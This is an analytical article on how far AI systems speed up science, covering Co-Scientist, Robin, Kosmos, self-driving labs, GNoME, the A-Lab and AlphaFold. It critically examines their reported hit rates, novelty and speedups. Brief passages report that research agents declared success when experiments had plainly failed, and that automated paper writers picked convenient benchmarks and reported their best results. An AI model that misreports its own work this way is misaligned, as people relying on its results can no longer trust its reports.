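Human judges showed a weaker preference for Co-Scientist. Biomedical experts ranked its answers to 11 research goals against those of three ordinary language models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have averaged 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

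Scientists choose the problem, and while the system runs they can criticise its hypotheses, add their own or change its direction. Afterwards they decide which proposals to test, and they run the experiments. Experts were involved in all three of the biomedical projects that Gottweis and colleagues present as validation.

### Drugs for leukaemia

The first project looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates to test on cancer cells in the laboratory. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited the cells. All three already had some evidence behind them. Binimetinib had reached a clinical trial in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, where it did little on its own. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients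 instead, which the cell experiments could not test.

Gottweis and colleagues then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts chose three from the resulting list, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, while the same effect on non-leukaemia control cells took 180. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold gap, because a useful drug has to harm cancer cells at doses that spare healthy ones. But the other three leukaemia lines required 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was barely more toxic to one of them than to the control cells, and less toxic to the other two.

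The system also proposed seven drug combinations. The drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects in one cell line but sometimes weakened them in another.

Four of the eight single drugs worked, but it is hard to judge whether that hit rate is good because the experiment had no comparison set of drugs that oncologists had picked without AI. Many cancer drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, so a competent oncologist might have done as well. Calculating a speedup would also require knowing how long the ordinary search takes. Gottweis and colleagues describe the experiments as an early check that cannot replace preclinical and clinical testing.

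### Targets for liver fibrosis

The second project did include a human competitor. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, was looking for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, one carefully prepared prompt set the research area and the experimental method. Co-Scientist proposed targeting three kinds of protein that affect how genes are switched on and off, and suggested drugs that act on them. Peltz picked two other drugs from the literature. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that neither of his drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's three reduced fibrosis. One of those two, vorinostat, is already approved as a cancer drug.

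This is the best comparison in any of the Co-Scientist reports, but it involves only five drugs and one expert. If two of the five drugs work, there is a 30% chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three by luck alone. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics also disputed the novelty of the results, telling New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to counter fibrosis (*Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*).

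### Ten years and two days

José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa of Imperial College London study stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but needs the tail of a virus to inject its DNA into a new cell. These tails usually fit only certain bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs appear in very different species. Penadés's team had found that the shells can attach to tails from many different viruses, and each kind of tail lets them into different hosts. Before publishing this finding, the team asked Co-Scientist to explain the spread. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, with the correct one ranked first.

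The press reported this in headlines such as Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. Penadés asked Google whether it had seen his unpublished work, and the company said it had not. The match is still impressive, but the 10 years and the 2 days cover different work.

Co-Scientist received the team's research question, the introduction to their paper and their list of references, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). The researchers had therefore already noticed the puzzle, judged it worth solving and selected the relevant reading. They also knew the answer when they framed the question, and might have unintentionally included hints.

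Much of the answer was also already in print. New Scientist reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team on how these elements steal viral tails. The researchers then thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a virus infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it could also use tails floating outside cells. The remaining step was to drop the same-cell assumption, and Co-Scientist may have managed it partly because it overlooked the researchers' reason for keeping that assumption. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

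Most importantly, the team's years of work included experiments, and Co-Scientist did none. Dias da Costa told the BBC that the hypothesis mirrored "experimental results" that had taken the team several years. Co-Scientist produced five possible explanations, and people knew the first was right only because the laboratory had already tested it.

Google DeepMind writes that having the idea at the start would have saved the team years. That is plausible, because they could have skipped experiments on wrong ideas. The size of the speedup depends on how much of the decade the team spent looking for the right idea. If they spent five years on the search, including dead ends, and five confirming the idea, getting it in two days would have made the project about twice as fast. For a tenfold speedup, the search would need to have taken at least nine years.

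*Cell* published both the experimental work and the AI test in 2025. The second paper, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025), reports that some of the other four hypotheses opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories. Those hypotheses may be the fairer test, since nobody knew the answers in advance.

### Robin and macular degeneration

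FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that also analyses experimental data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, the main cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. They gave it only the name of the disease.

Robin read about 150 papers, listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease and ranked laboratory tests for studying them. The top-ranked test measured how well cells at the back of the eye swallow debris, which they do poorly in patients. After reading about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs and other compounds that might help the cells swallow debris better. The researchers tested the top five, using fluorescent beads instead of the debris Robin had suggested because the beads were easier to get. Robin analysed the results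 and found that a compound called Y-27632 worked. It then suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity, as well as a second set of drugs, ten of which the researchers tested. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use against glaucoma.

The second round was a smaller advance than it might seem, because ripasudil and Y-27632 block the same enzyme, and one of the papers Robin had found already reported that Y-27632 helps these eye cells swallow debris. Other researchers had suggested drugs of this type for the wet form of the disease, but Ghareeb and colleagues say Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because they help these cells swallow debris. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, welcomed comments that the idea was obvious in retrospect, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. The developers also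 agreed that it was not yet the kind of bold leap that game-playing AI has made.

The estimated size of the effect depended heavily on who analysed the data. In the 2025 preprint, ripasudil increased the swallowing of beads 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold in a human analysis. A later account, *Put the Lab in the Loop*, gives 1.89-fold for Robin and the same 1.75-fold for the humans. The drug increased swallowing in both analyses, but a laboratory relying on Robin's first figure would have overestimated the effect about fourfold.

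Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that a small team went from the first idea for the system to a submitted paper in two and a half months, including the time spent building Robin. That is quick, but no team did the same search without Robin, so there is no direct comparison. Ghareeb and colleagues mention lags of 5 to 22 years between a published insight and a drug's new use, but those lags include the time needed to reach a treatment for patients, and Robin's project stopped at experiments on cells in a dish.

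Nature published the Robin paper and Google's on the same day in May 2026. By then the researchers had confirmed effects in human eye cells grown from donor tissue, and Robin had proposed another mechanism involving the cells' daily rhythm and an experimental drug, KL001. Nobody had yet tested ripasudil in people with dry macular degeneration.

### Kosmos and its six months of work

In November 2025 many of the same researchers presented a system in *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and the system alternates between data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours. An average run reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Scientists who had worked with the developers estimated that the work done in a long run would have taken them about six months.

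Six months of 40-hour weeks is roughly 1,040 hours, so the estimate implies a task speedup of nearly 90 times. The estimate is self-reported and covers work the scientists had not done, some of which they might never have done. The six months also exclude the time spent collecting the data that Kosmos needed before it could start.

The developers also measured accuracy. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was about 85% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for statements about the literature, but only 58% for those that interpreted or combined findings. Interpretation is what a scientist would most want from a co-scientist. Someone has to check the report, because an argument that depended on ten statements of average accuracy would be free of errors only about 10% of the time if errors were independent.

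Mitchener and colleagues highlighted seven findings from Kosmos. Three reproduced results that human researchers had already reached but Kosmos had not looked up, and four were new. As with the bacterial hypothesis, the reproduced findings are easier to trust, but the new ones would be more useful if confirmed.

### Nanobodies and automated papers

The Virtual Lab, a system from Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, divides work among AI agents that act as a principal investigator, several specialists and a critic. Swanson, Wu and colleagues described it in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Nature, 2025). The human researchers chose the problem of designing nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies and wrote a workflow that linked several specialised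 protein models.

The laboratory tested 92 designs. More than 90% could be produced in soluble form, but only two stood out for binding better to a recent variant while still binding to the original virus. The researchers found that some of the changes improved on the unmodified nanobodies, but they did not compare the designs with those of a human team using the same protein models, so it is unclear how much the agents added. Designs that bind in a laboratory test are also still far from being treatments.

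Machine-learning research can be automated more fully because its experiments are computer programs. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, generates an idea, writes and runs the code, drafts a paper and reviews it, at a cost of about $15 per paper. In 2025 the company submitted three papers from a second version to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed. The company's staff had selected the three papers from a larger set, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does.

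Outsiders could examine these systems because much of the code is public. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart ran the first version of the AI Scientist and found that 5 of 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. The system also labelled well-known ideas as new. Still, a complete paper took only about three and a half hours of human work, far less than an ordinary paper needs. *The more you automate, the less you see* looks for subtler faults in two such systems, including the second version of the AI Scientist, such as choosing convenient benchmarks and reporting the best of several results. Reviewers caught these faults far more reliably with the code and logs than with only the finished paper.

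*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were writing the code or evaluating the results, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. Recurring problems included agents drifting from the original plan when it became difficult and declaring success when an experiment had plainly failed. Newer models would probably do better, but a report of four attempts that includes the failures is better evidence about reliability than a report of a single success.

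### From one success to an average

| System and project | Outputs tested | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | 8 single drugs | 4 inhibited cancer cells | No drugs chosen without AI |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 targets | 2 reduced fibrosis | 2 drugs chosen by an expert; neither worked |
| Co-Scientist, gene transfer | Top-ranked hypothesis | Correct | The laboratory's own unpublished answer |
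| Robin, macular degeneration | 15 candidates in two rounds | At least 2 worked in cells | Untreated cells |
| Virtual Lab, nanobodies | 92 designs | 2 stood out | The unmodified nanobodies |
| AI Scientist, second version | 3 papers | 1 passed workshop review | The workshop's usual threshold |

These results establish that language models can propose ideas that pass a first laboratory test. That would have surprised most biologists in 2022, and one well-documented case is enough to show it. The range of ideas is still fairly narrow. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both Nature papers rely entirely on biological data and mostly test simple hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that".

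Estimating the average speedup from AI co-scientists requires data on failures as well as successes. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a five-year project and use an AI co-scientist. One gets a suggestion that lets it finish in a year, while the other nine each lose three months testing suggestions that fail. The first laboratory can truthfully report a fivefold speedup, but the ten projects together take 48.25 years instead of 50, a speedup of 1.04. If the other nine had each saved a year instead, the combined speedup would be 1.35, but the first laboratory's report would be the same.

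Readers rarely learn how many projects were attempted for each published success. Google had entered 203 research goals into Co-Scientist by February 2025, and the Nature paper reports laboratory results for three problems. This is legitimate, because many of the goals were used only to evaluate the software, and testing them all would have cost too much. But readers can't tell from three problems how often a scientist with a new question would get a useful answer.

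Independent replication is also scarce. The bacterial mechanism has solid experimental support, but that support comes from the team that posed the question. No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the leukaemia screen or Robin's experiment with ripasudil. Maria Liakata, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons in 2025 that the Co-Scientist study was more of a showcase, and that other scientists would need Google's cooperation to replicate it. In May 2026, however, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would open a version of the system to individual researchers. It now also pays some independent scientists to test AI-generated hypotheses in the laboratory. If they publish every test, including the failures, their results will provide the first hit rate that does not depend on which cases the developers chose to report.

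## Automated laboratories and materials discovery

Co-Scientist and Robin proposed experiments, and people carried them out. An automated laboratory, often called a self-driving laboratory, also does much of the bench work. Software picks an experiment, robots run it, and the software uses the result to pick the next one. Such laboratories could speed up some of the physical work that a chatbot can't do.

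### How the cycle works

Suppose a chemist wants a thin metal film that conducts electricity as well as possible, and she can vary four things, such as the temperature and the proportions of the ingredients. The software starts with a few tests and fits a statistical model to the results. For every untested recipe, the model predicts the conductivity and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The software picks a recipe that should conduct well, or one whose prediction is so uncertain that the film might conduct well. Robots make the film and measure it, and the software refits the model and picks again.

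This method of choosing, which statisticians call Bayesian optimisation, is older than chatbots. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces the basic cycle to Eve, an earlier robotic system for drug discovery. It adds that newer laboratories increasingly use language models to work with their software and protocols.

### The acceleration factor

Researchers usually measure the benefit by counting experiments:

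**acceleration factor = experiments the reference strategy needs / experiments the system needs**

Both methods have to reach the same result. If the chemist needed 60 films to reach her target by picking recipes at random, and the software needed 10, the acceleration factor would be 6. At one film a day, she would save 50 days. If the rest of her project took 240 days, the whole project would shrink from 300 days to 250, a research speedup of 1.2. If she could have reached the target in 15 films using her own judgement, the software's acceleration factor compared with her would be only 1.5.

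*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 acceleration factors from published studies, ranging from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. Only seven came from studies that ran new experiments for both of the strategies being compared. The others came from studies that replayed old data or used simulations. This does not seem to have inflated the overall median, because the seven experimental comparisons had a higher median of 18.

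A bigger problem is that most of the studies compared the software with random sampling, and some with an evenly spaced grid, but few chemists work either way. The review's only comparison of an optimiser with people gave a factor of 1.3. In that simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10. The experts had an easy task because there was only one variable to adjust.

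The software did better in a harder contest against 50 expert chemists to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables. The chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but the software's average had passed theirs by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments, the software had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Acceleration factors measured against simpler strategies also tended to be larger when there were more variables.

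The acceleration factor also depends on the target. In one study of tough mechanical structures, a grid search needed 18 times as many experiments as the software to reach the grid's best result. With the software's own best result as the target, the factor was 56. The factor does not account for how long each experiment takes or for robots' ability to work through the night, so a median of 6 does not mean that these laboratories work six times faster than chemists. The calendar speedup could be larger or smaller.

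### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Researchers have to decide what to make before an optimiser can help. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published a list of candidates. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, used neural networks called GNoME and quantum-mechanical calculations to search for stable inorganic crystals. In these calculations, a crystal is stable if it cannot lower its energy by separating into other known compounds. The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in the Materials Project, a database of materials. About 381,000 were still stable when the new structures were added to the comparison. Merchant and colleagues described this as almost a tenfold increase in the number of known stable crystals.

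Laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals by then, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*. That is about one for every 500 on the stable list. Their work supports some of the predictions, but because the laboratories worked independently, it doesn't show that GNoME helped anyone make a material sooner.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined part of the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Both are experimental materials chemists, and they welcomed the approach in principle. They matched each of ten randomly chosen entries from the stable list to a known structure type. They also counted more than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the list, that contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which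 few laboratories could use.

Their main objection is that the calculations behind GNoME don't account for disorder. In many real crystals, two similar metals are scattered at random over the same set of positions. The calculations give each metal its own positions, partly because they describe matter at absolute zero, where heat does not mix the atoms. A predicted compound can therefore look new when it is an ordered arrangement of a known, disordered compound.

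It is unclear how much of the list has this problem. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, searched for known disordered versions of 50,000 GNoME structures and found them for only 0.73%. They call this a lower bound, because GNoME covers many combinations of elements that chemists have barely explored. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) tested 23 entries that had failed a plausibility check by swapping similar atoms between positions. In 18 of them, the swaps took so little energy that the predicted order would not survive at room temperature. All ten experimental crystals given the same test kept their order. Because the 23 entries were already suspect, the share for the whole list probably lies between these two results.

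Silicon Republic reported that a DeepMind spokesperson told The Register the company stood by "all claims" in the GNoME paper. The calculations may well be correct by the paper's standard of stability. The dispute is over whether a structure that meets that standard should be called a new material.

### The A-Lab and its 41 compounds

Nature published the GNoME paper on the same day as a paper about the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The A-Lab paper, originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

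The targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable and that would survive in air. For each one, language-processing software trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and ground the product. They then measured how it scattered X-rays, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on the crystal's structure. Other software compared the pattern with simulated ones to identify the product. If less than half of it was the target, an algorithm used the failed reactions to plan a better recipe.

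Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They estimated that two thirds of the claimed successes were known disordered compounds. They also argued that the software had tested the wrong hypothesis, because it checked whether the target could explain the X-ray pattern without checking whether known compounds explained it just as well. Robert Palgrave of University College London, who led the critique with Leslie Schoop of Princeton, told Chemistry World (2024) that the software's pattern fitting was "completely novice human level".

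Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave's early criticisms in December 2023, posting further data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Nature published an *Author Correction* in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. In it, the A-Lab team explained that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the work.

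| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "… synthesis of novel materials" | "… synthesis of inorganic materials" |
| Targets | 58 | 57, after removal of one that was in the training data |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36, with four more inconclusive |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

The correction largely concedes the point about novelty, but it is harder to settle whether the A-Lab made what it set out to make. In the corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. By that rule, a laboratory can succeed by making a compound that chemists already knew. Yamazaki and colleagues found that 22 of 35 reported successes had known disordered counterparts, which agrees closely with the original critique. A search described in *Geographic-style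 maps with a local novelty distance* took only seconds to find a close match in a database of known crystals for every compound the A-Lab had reported. A close match is not necessarily the same compound, but running such a search before publication would have raised the question of whether the compounds were new.

The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their target. Recipes modelled on published work produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and recipes from the algorithm that learned from failures produced the other six. No team of chemists attempted the same targets for comparison, so the paper gives no estimate of the speedup.

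Similar mistakes have occurred since. MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, proposed an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Yamazaki and colleagues report that the material made in the laboratory was a variant of a known disordered compound.

### GPT-5 and 36,000 protein mixtures

The largest experiment of this kind in 2025 and 2026 aimed to make an existing process, cell-free protein synthesis, cheaper, so the argument about novelty does not apply to it. The process makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells, in a mixture that also contains DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. It is useful for testing designed proteins quickly, but the mixture is expensive and its ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

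OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. GPT-5 designed plates with 78 mixtures, each repeated four times, and a program rejected designs the robots could not carry out. The robots prepared and incubated the accepted mixtures and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, including 29,527 in the six rounds designed by GPT-5.

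The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in August 2025. Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices as Olsen and colleagues but took the older recipe's yield from the published report, so differences between the two laboratories could explain part of the gap.

GPT-5's choices accounted for only part of the saving. By the published figures, a litre of the new mixture cost about $1,280 instead of $1,676 and produced 27% more protein. Most of the drop in cost per litre came from using less cell extract and less DNA, which made up more than 90% of the older recipe's cost. The laboratory's protocol fixed the amounts of both, and GPT-5's task was to find a combination of the other, cheaper ingredients that raised the yield.

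Even the higher yield has several possible causes. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the cell extract and switched to a different DNA design. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Performance then jumped, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed. GPT-5 had proposed several of the ingredients in the published recipe before it had access to the paper, which suggests it was not merely copying.

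Smith and colleagues believe that work at this scale and speed would have been impossible without the autonomous laboratory. That is plausible for the robots, because mixing 36,000 solutions by hand would be very laborious. But the experiment does not show how much GPT-5 sped up the work, because no chemist or conventional optimisation program had the same robots and number of tests for comparison. A conventional optimiser might have reached $422 with fewer mixtures, or not at all.

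The study comes entirely from employees of the two companies, but it gives the recipes and much of the method. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the result covers one protein and one system, and that people had to improve the protocols and handle the ingredients. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, six yielded enough protein to detect with a standard laboratory test.

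### From a sample to a useful material

Other laboratories have reported narrower advances. In June 2026, NC State announced a system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions for better ways to make industrial chemicals (*Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand*, 2026). At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the AutoLabs system turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot and checks them for errors. An expert still has to supervise it (Rock-Torcivia, *Inside AutoLabs*, 2026).

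Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Automated laboratories address that bottleneck, but so far only in some fields. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories mostly handle certain chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that the equipment can be prohibitively expensive.

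Researchers can still have much work to do after AI makes a prediction, as in a project described by Helix (2026). The team took AI-generated candidates, removed those with rare or toxic elements and chose six to make. Their report identifies one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. One team member expects the next attempt to go faster, but this has not been measured.

Before a confirmed crystal can be used in a battery or a solar panel, someone has to show that it does something useful, that it lasts and that a factory can make it at a reasonable price. The A-Lab chose its targets because they were likely to be stable, and its experiment ended once the software had identified the powder. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have followed AI-suggested materials as far as prototypes, but MIT disowned that study.

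Automated laboratories have made it quicker to choose and run certain experiments, but neither they nor GNoME has been shown to bring useful materials to market sooner. GNoME's list could eventually prove valuable. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that most materials breakthroughs came from exploring compounds chemists already knew, so a longer list of real compounds would give chemists more to explore.

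## Protein science: structure prediction and faster design cycles

Protein designers also work in cycles of choosing, making and testing. A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Designers devise new chains that should fold into useful shapes. Many make binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, because a binder can block a virus or mark a cancer cell. Antibodies are binders made by the immune system.

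### One design cycle

Suppose a designer wants a binder that covers the patch a virus uses to enter cells.

1. **Choosing the target.** She needs the shape of the virus's protein. Solving one structure by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. For many proteins she can now look up a prediction in minutes.
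2. **Generating candidates.** Around 2020 she would have used software that fitted small protein shapes against the patch and calculated which amino acids suited them. Now a generative model proposes shapes made for that patch.
3. **Filtering.** The older software ranked candidates by their calculated energy. Now she also runs a structure predictor on each one, and discards it if the predicted shape does not match the design or does not sit on the patch.
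4. **Ordering DNA.** A supplier makes DNA that encodes each candidate, typically in one to two weeks for a few dozen genes. Large pools of thousands of designs take longer to prepare and check.
5. **Expressing the protein.** Bacteria or yeast read the DNA and make the protein, which takes a few days. Cell-free mixtures can do the same job.
6. **Measuring binding.** With a few dozen candidates, she purifies each and measures its binding directly, in about a day. With thousands, she has yeast cells display the candidates on their surfaces and sorts out the cells that catch the target, which takes weeks.
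7. **Starting again.** If nothing binds well enough, she changes the best candidates and orders more DNA.

AI has made the first three steps much faster. The next three involve much the same chemistry and biology as before, but take less time when she has fewer candidates to test.

### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

A chain of only 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, so a computer can't try them all. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, instead compares a protein's sequence with evolutionarily related sequences from many organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on known structures uses these patterns to predict coordinates for the whole chain, with a confidence score for each amino acid. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes a complementary approach, protein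 language models, which learn from hundreds of millions of sequences.

Scientists test such predictions in a contest called CASP, whose organisers hold back newly solved structures until the entries are in. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures the share of amino acids in the right place. Hill and Stein report that winning teams rarely averaged above 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold2 nearly 90 in 2020, about the level assessors considered as good as an experimental result. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) write in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* that predicting the structures of single proteins was largely solved by the contest's sixteenth round.

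Other prediction problems remain. A protein can change shape when it meets a drug or another protein, but AlphaFold2 usually predicts one default shape. About 10% of the amino acids it places with very high confidence are wrong by a meaningful distance, according to a comparison of around 100 structures that Hill and Stein cite. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026), CASP founder John Moult said that a "whole string" of problems was still not fully solved.

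### What AlphaFold changed in research

In July 2021 DeepMind released about 365,000 predicted protein structures for free, and a year later the total was more than 200 million. Experimenters had taken five decades to solve the structures of about 130,000 different proteins. The speedup on this task is very large, and because the release was sudden, economists could study how related research changed afterward.

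Hill and Stein first looked at whether AlphaFold had replaced experiments. Laboratories deposited new experimental structures at about the same rate after its release as before, and over 60% of the latest deposits used data collected after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects. But scientists did start using AlphaFold in X-ray crystallography, the most common method, where the data are easier to interpret with a similar known structure as a starting point. By early 2024, an AlphaFold prediction was the reported starting point for more than half of the solved proteins without a close known relative, compared with about 10% of those that had a close relative. These percentages cover only crystal structures solved from a starting point that the depositors named.

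They then asked whether biologists had turned to different proteins. Among 546,646 well-catalogued proteins, 8% already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little for them. The other 92% served as the treated group. Hill and Stein compared how the number of papers about each group changed, leaving out papers that reported structures:

**relative change = (unsolved after / unsolved before) / (solved after / solved before)**

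Research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how papers about several proteins were counted. The estimates imply that yearly papers per protein fell in both groups, to about 71% of the earlier level for unsolved proteins and 61% for solved ones. The ratio of those two figures gives the 16%. Part of the fall is probably due to the delay before curators link new papers to proteins. The study therefore shows that attention shifted toward less-studied proteins, but not that biologists published more in total.

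AlphaFold helped Andrea Pauli's laboratory form a hypothesis about fertilisation in zebrafish. The team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the previously unsolved structure of a sperm protein, Tmem81, which led the team to suspect that it formed a complex with two other sperm proteins. The team then confirmed this by experiment.

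Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, which they measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimated effect was 2%, but its confidence interval runs from about −22% to +34%, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on basic research. Drug companies also keep many of their tests private. If there was no shift, one possible reason is that a company cannot determine from a protein's shape alone whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

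In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) calculated AlphaFold2's coverage of about 530,000 proteins, meaning the share of each protein's chain that it predicts with usable confidence. They then tested whether experiments increased more after 2021 on proteins with higher coverage, controlling for size, earlier research and other traits. Going from no coverage to full coverage raised total deposits by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already studied before 2017 by 64%. Few proteins have coverage near zero, so a more realistic comparison is between the top and bottom quarters, which differed by 14% in total deposits and 21% in follow-up deposits.

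The number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the new ones tended to be closer to known structures. Follow-up work often showed a protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule, which AlphaFold2 handles less well. Deposits of entirely new folds became less common, and Mohnen and Gans worry that later AI systems will therefore have less varied training data. But the move away from first structures had partly begun before AlphaFold2. The result for total deposits also depends on the adjustments, because in the raw data deposits rose most for proteins with low coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to improvements in electron microscopy, which favoured large proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts less well.

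The two studies seem to disagree about whether AlphaFold broadened research because they measured different activities. A biologist can use a prediction to study what a neglected protein does without ever solving its structure. Her paper would count toward Hill and Stein's shift but would not appear in Mohnen and Gans's data on deposits. Their findings on total deposits are also compatible, since experiments can move from one protein to another while the total stays level.

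According to Hill and Stein, Jerry Qian's 2026 study found that, within narrow classes of proteins, structural biologists moved away from the proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts very well, especially if few other scientists needed the structure. Hill and Stein saw almost no such movement across all deposits, so it may be confined to proteins that are close substitutes. In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli studied academic laboratories that had competed in CASP when the first AlphaFold beat them in 2018. Laboratories led by generalists shrank, while those led by specialists grew and hired more computer scientists. AlphaFold thus changed who did the work, but Cavalli's comparison does not measure whether the work went faster.

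A survey of structural biologists gives some idea of why experiments continued. Asked whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation, 29% said never, 42% said usually not, and only 6% said always or most of the time. These figures are from a later version of Hill and Stein's paper, as quoted in *What Was AlphaFold?*, a newsletter post by AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project that is highly critical of AI companies. The post also reports that laboratory researchers now spend 40% of their time on structure determination, down from 47%. If they solved as many structures and did as much other work as before, structure determination became 1.3 times as fast and their work as a whole 1.1 times as fast. This is only a rough indication, because they may instead have changed how much of each they do.

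### Designing a protein that does not exist

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, whereas a protein designer starts with the desired shape and has to find a sequence that folds into it.

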